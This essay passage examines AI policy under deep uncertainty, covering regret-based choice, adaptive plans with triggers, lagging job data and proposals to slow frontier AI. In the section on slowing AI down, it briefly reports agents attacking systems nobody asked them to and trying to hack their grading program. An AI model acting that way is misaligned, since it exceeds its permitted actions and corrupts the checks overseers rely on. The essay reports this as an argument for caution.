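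Climate researchers have applied the rule on a larger scale. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), they built 100 models from published work, derived candidate policies from them, and tested each policy across all 100 models. They found that guarding against errors in any one model favored faster emissions cuts.

Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret has two weaknesses. The worst future on the list can decide the result however unlikely it is, so somebody has to decide which futures are too far-fetched to include. The choice can also depend on options that nobody picks. Suppose the government considers a fourth policy, a public fund that buys large stakes in AI companies, which Anthropic's *Economic policy responses* includes among its ideas for fast-moving scenarios. Say it costs $200 billion if change is slow, $150 billion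 if it is moderate and $20 billion if it is fast. Its largest regret is $190 billion, so the government rejects it. But because it is the cheapest option under fast change, including it raises every other policy's regret in that future, and the regret from expanding the insurance rises to $160 billion. The basic income now has the smallest maximum regret, though neither its cost nor the cost of expanding the insurance has changed. Regret is therefore more useful for finding a plan's weak points than for making the final decision.

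### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can also start with a cheap policy and change it if the evidence changes. An adaptive plan specifies what to measure, what level of each measurement will trigger action, and what the action will be. RAND's analysts kept the first steps of the water agency's plan but added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. Failures fell from 120 to about 30. The agency then added some early improvements to recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25.

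In the example above, an adaptive plan might keep today's insurance but prepare an expansion and a basic income for later. If it costs $15 billion under slow change, $45 billion under moderate change and $130 billion under fast change, its largest regret is $20 billion. But if change is fast and the trigger comes too late, the plan might cost $250 billion. Its regret would then be $140 billion, twice the regret from expanding the insurance at the start.

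Nobody seems to have published a full robust-decision analysis of AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes one that would use thousands of generated scenarios. Sytsma's 1,000 simulations of Agent World and Tool World resemble the second step of such an analysis, but they compare kinds of AI rather than government plans. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers taxes, debt and support for workers under several combinations of faster growth, lost jobs and rising inequality.

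Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closest to an adaptive plan for jobs, because it matches policies to levels of unemployment. At 10%, the government would expand unemployment insurance and add support for the worst-hit industries. At unprecedented levels, it would replace the incomes of a large share of workers and fund this with new taxes. Anthropic is less certain about these last proposals.

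Testing such a plan requires a model that includes the plan's effects. Anthropic's scenario tool leaves out policy responses, business cycles and possible falls in demand, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Researchers therefore could not use it to find out whether a plan would fail because laid-off workers stop spending.

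AI companies' safety policies already include triggers, which require a company to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that each trigger covers only one company and one type of danger. If AI agents caused a cyberattack that also disabled safety systems in biology laboratories, the companies, cloud providers and public agencies involved might be discussing a joint response for the first time.

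Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each organization would file a plan for a set of specified emergencies, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Organizations could share these plans even if they disagreed about how likely an emergency was. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The penalty matters because a company can rewrite its own promises. For example, *The AI Race*, an essay on a personal website, reports that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its safety policy in early 2026.

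### Whether the warning data exist

A trigger is only reliable if the measurement behind it is, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes that Anthropic's plan for jobs relies on better economic measurement. Lichtenberg describes five measures of AI exposure that Torsten Slok compared in July 2026. One uses records of what workers do with Claude, and another uses the same kind of records from Microsoft Copilot. A third uses experts' judgments of which job skills AI could replace, a fourth uses ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness for each task, and a fifth counts mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. None of them counts jobs that people have actually lost. If a government promised retraining once half of an occupation's tasks were exposed, telemarketers might qualify immediately under one measure and never under another.

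The unemployment rate comes closer, but it counts only people who are looking for work. A plan tied to 10% unemployment could therefore miss many of the workers whom economists expect to leave the labor force if AI advances rapidly.

Official job counts arrive quickly but can change a lot afterwards. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its monthly figure about three weeks after the week it surveys, then revises it as more employers reply. In August 2025, it cut its estimate of combined job growth for May and June from 291,000 to 33,000. A trigger set to go off after two consecutive months of job growth below 50,000 would have gone off about a month late. Governments can tolerate that delay in an ordinary downturn.

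Private payroll data are faster, and Erik Brynjolfsson's dashboard uses them to track 4.6 million workers in near-real time. But those workers are spread over more than 730 occupations, an average of about 6,300 in each. If one in 12 is aged 22 to 25, a 4% fall in young workers in an average-sized occupation is about 21 people, which could easily happen by chance. The dashboard is better suited to spotting a decline across many occupations exposed to AI than to triggering help for one of them.

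Data on the most capable models are worse, because outsiders mostly test what companies release. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, the internal model's time horizon could be about three times as long at the current doubling time. A regulator who tracks only public models would then underestimate both what AI can do and how fast the company's research is moving. Keeping a model internal would at least delay its effects on the rest of the economy.

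### When the delay is longer than the time left

Suppose a court can handle 8,000 AI-drafted claims a month. It now receives 1,000, and the number doubles every two months. The court has agreed that when claims reach 2,000 a month, it will start training its staff to sort them with AI. The training takes three months.

Monthly claims reach the trigger of 2,000 in month two and overload the court at 8,000 in month six. Training takes three months, so the court must start it within a month of the trigger. If the figures take three months to reach the court's managers, training starts in month five and ends in month eight. By then the court has been overloaded for two months and is receiving 16,000 claims a month.

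The court could set a lower trigger. Reporting and training take six months in all, during which claims double three times, so the trigger has to be one eighth of capacity, or 1,000 claims. If claims doubled every month, it would have to be 1/64 of capacity, or 125 claims. One busy law firm could set off a trigger that low. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

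Shortening the delays would be better. A court can count its own filings every day, although it may struggle to tell which ones AI drafted, and it can train some staff in advance. If claims doubled only every eight months, the court would have 16 months between the trigger and the overload, so a three-month reporting delay would hardly matter. Late data do the most damage when change is fast, which is also when an adaptive plan most depends on its trigger.

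### Slowing AI down to gain time

Another way to gain time is to slow the change itself. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. That September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and public debate can keep up.

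Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI progress has accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a large group of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

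The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
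3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The forecast of six to 12 months is uncertain, but the case for slowing down doesn't depend entirely on it, because slower change leaves more time to notice and correct mistakes, including those nobody predicted. If claims in the court example doubled every four months instead of every two, the original trigger would work even with the three-month reporting delay.

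However, slowing new models may not slow the use of existing ones. If today's models already draft claims well enough, filings can keep doubling while companies hold back the next model. If a group of firms is close to the point where they all switch to agents, a drop in the price of existing models could also trigger the switch. Amodei's plan is better suited to dangers that come from new capabilities, such as more damaging cyberattacks, than to sudden changes in how many people use existing models.

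Even for new capabilities, the proposed measures might not gain much time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit, under which a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial, if it continued throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the waiting period would not gain enough time to complete one year-long rule-making.

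### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He expects that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. *Cyber attacks?* (Blanchette and Vaast, 2026), a response to his September essay, calls for better anticipatory thinking, a structured effort to imagine unlikely but very damaging failures before they happen. Blanchette and Vaast want companies and governments to build it into testing and oversight instead of patching each failure afterwards.

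Anticipating failures helps with the weakness of triggers, which can only warn of problems that somebody has thought to measure. But it is hard to know whether people have become better at it or have only written longer lists. Before each trial with a group of agents, testers could list the failures they expect, then calculate what share of the actual failures were on the list. If that share didn't rise from trial to trial, extra time would be better spent building backups than trying to anticipate failures.

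### Cost, competition and enforcement

Delay could also cause deaths by postponing cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a delay of several months would lead to many deaths. Whether it would save more lives than that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the delay would reduce that chance, and nobody can estimate either with confidence.

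Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that the proposed measures match the danger, and quotes Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company currently in the lead. An equal slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead, which is a good reason to let someone else set the limits but doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, suggests a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. An assembly that needs months to deliberate could set general limits but couldn't rule on each new model.

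Enforcement is the hardest problem. Eight months before Amodei proposed his plan, he argued against it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop. In November, he still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz accepts this but finds Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

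Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, democratic countries might manage without such an agreement. Neither can show how long the safety research will take, so choosing between the two plans is also a decision under deep uncertainty.

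Governments can prepare for the possibility that nobody slows AI development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and on keeping its options open, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its AI agents is safer at any speed of progress, and buying the backup equipment doesn't require an agreement with China.
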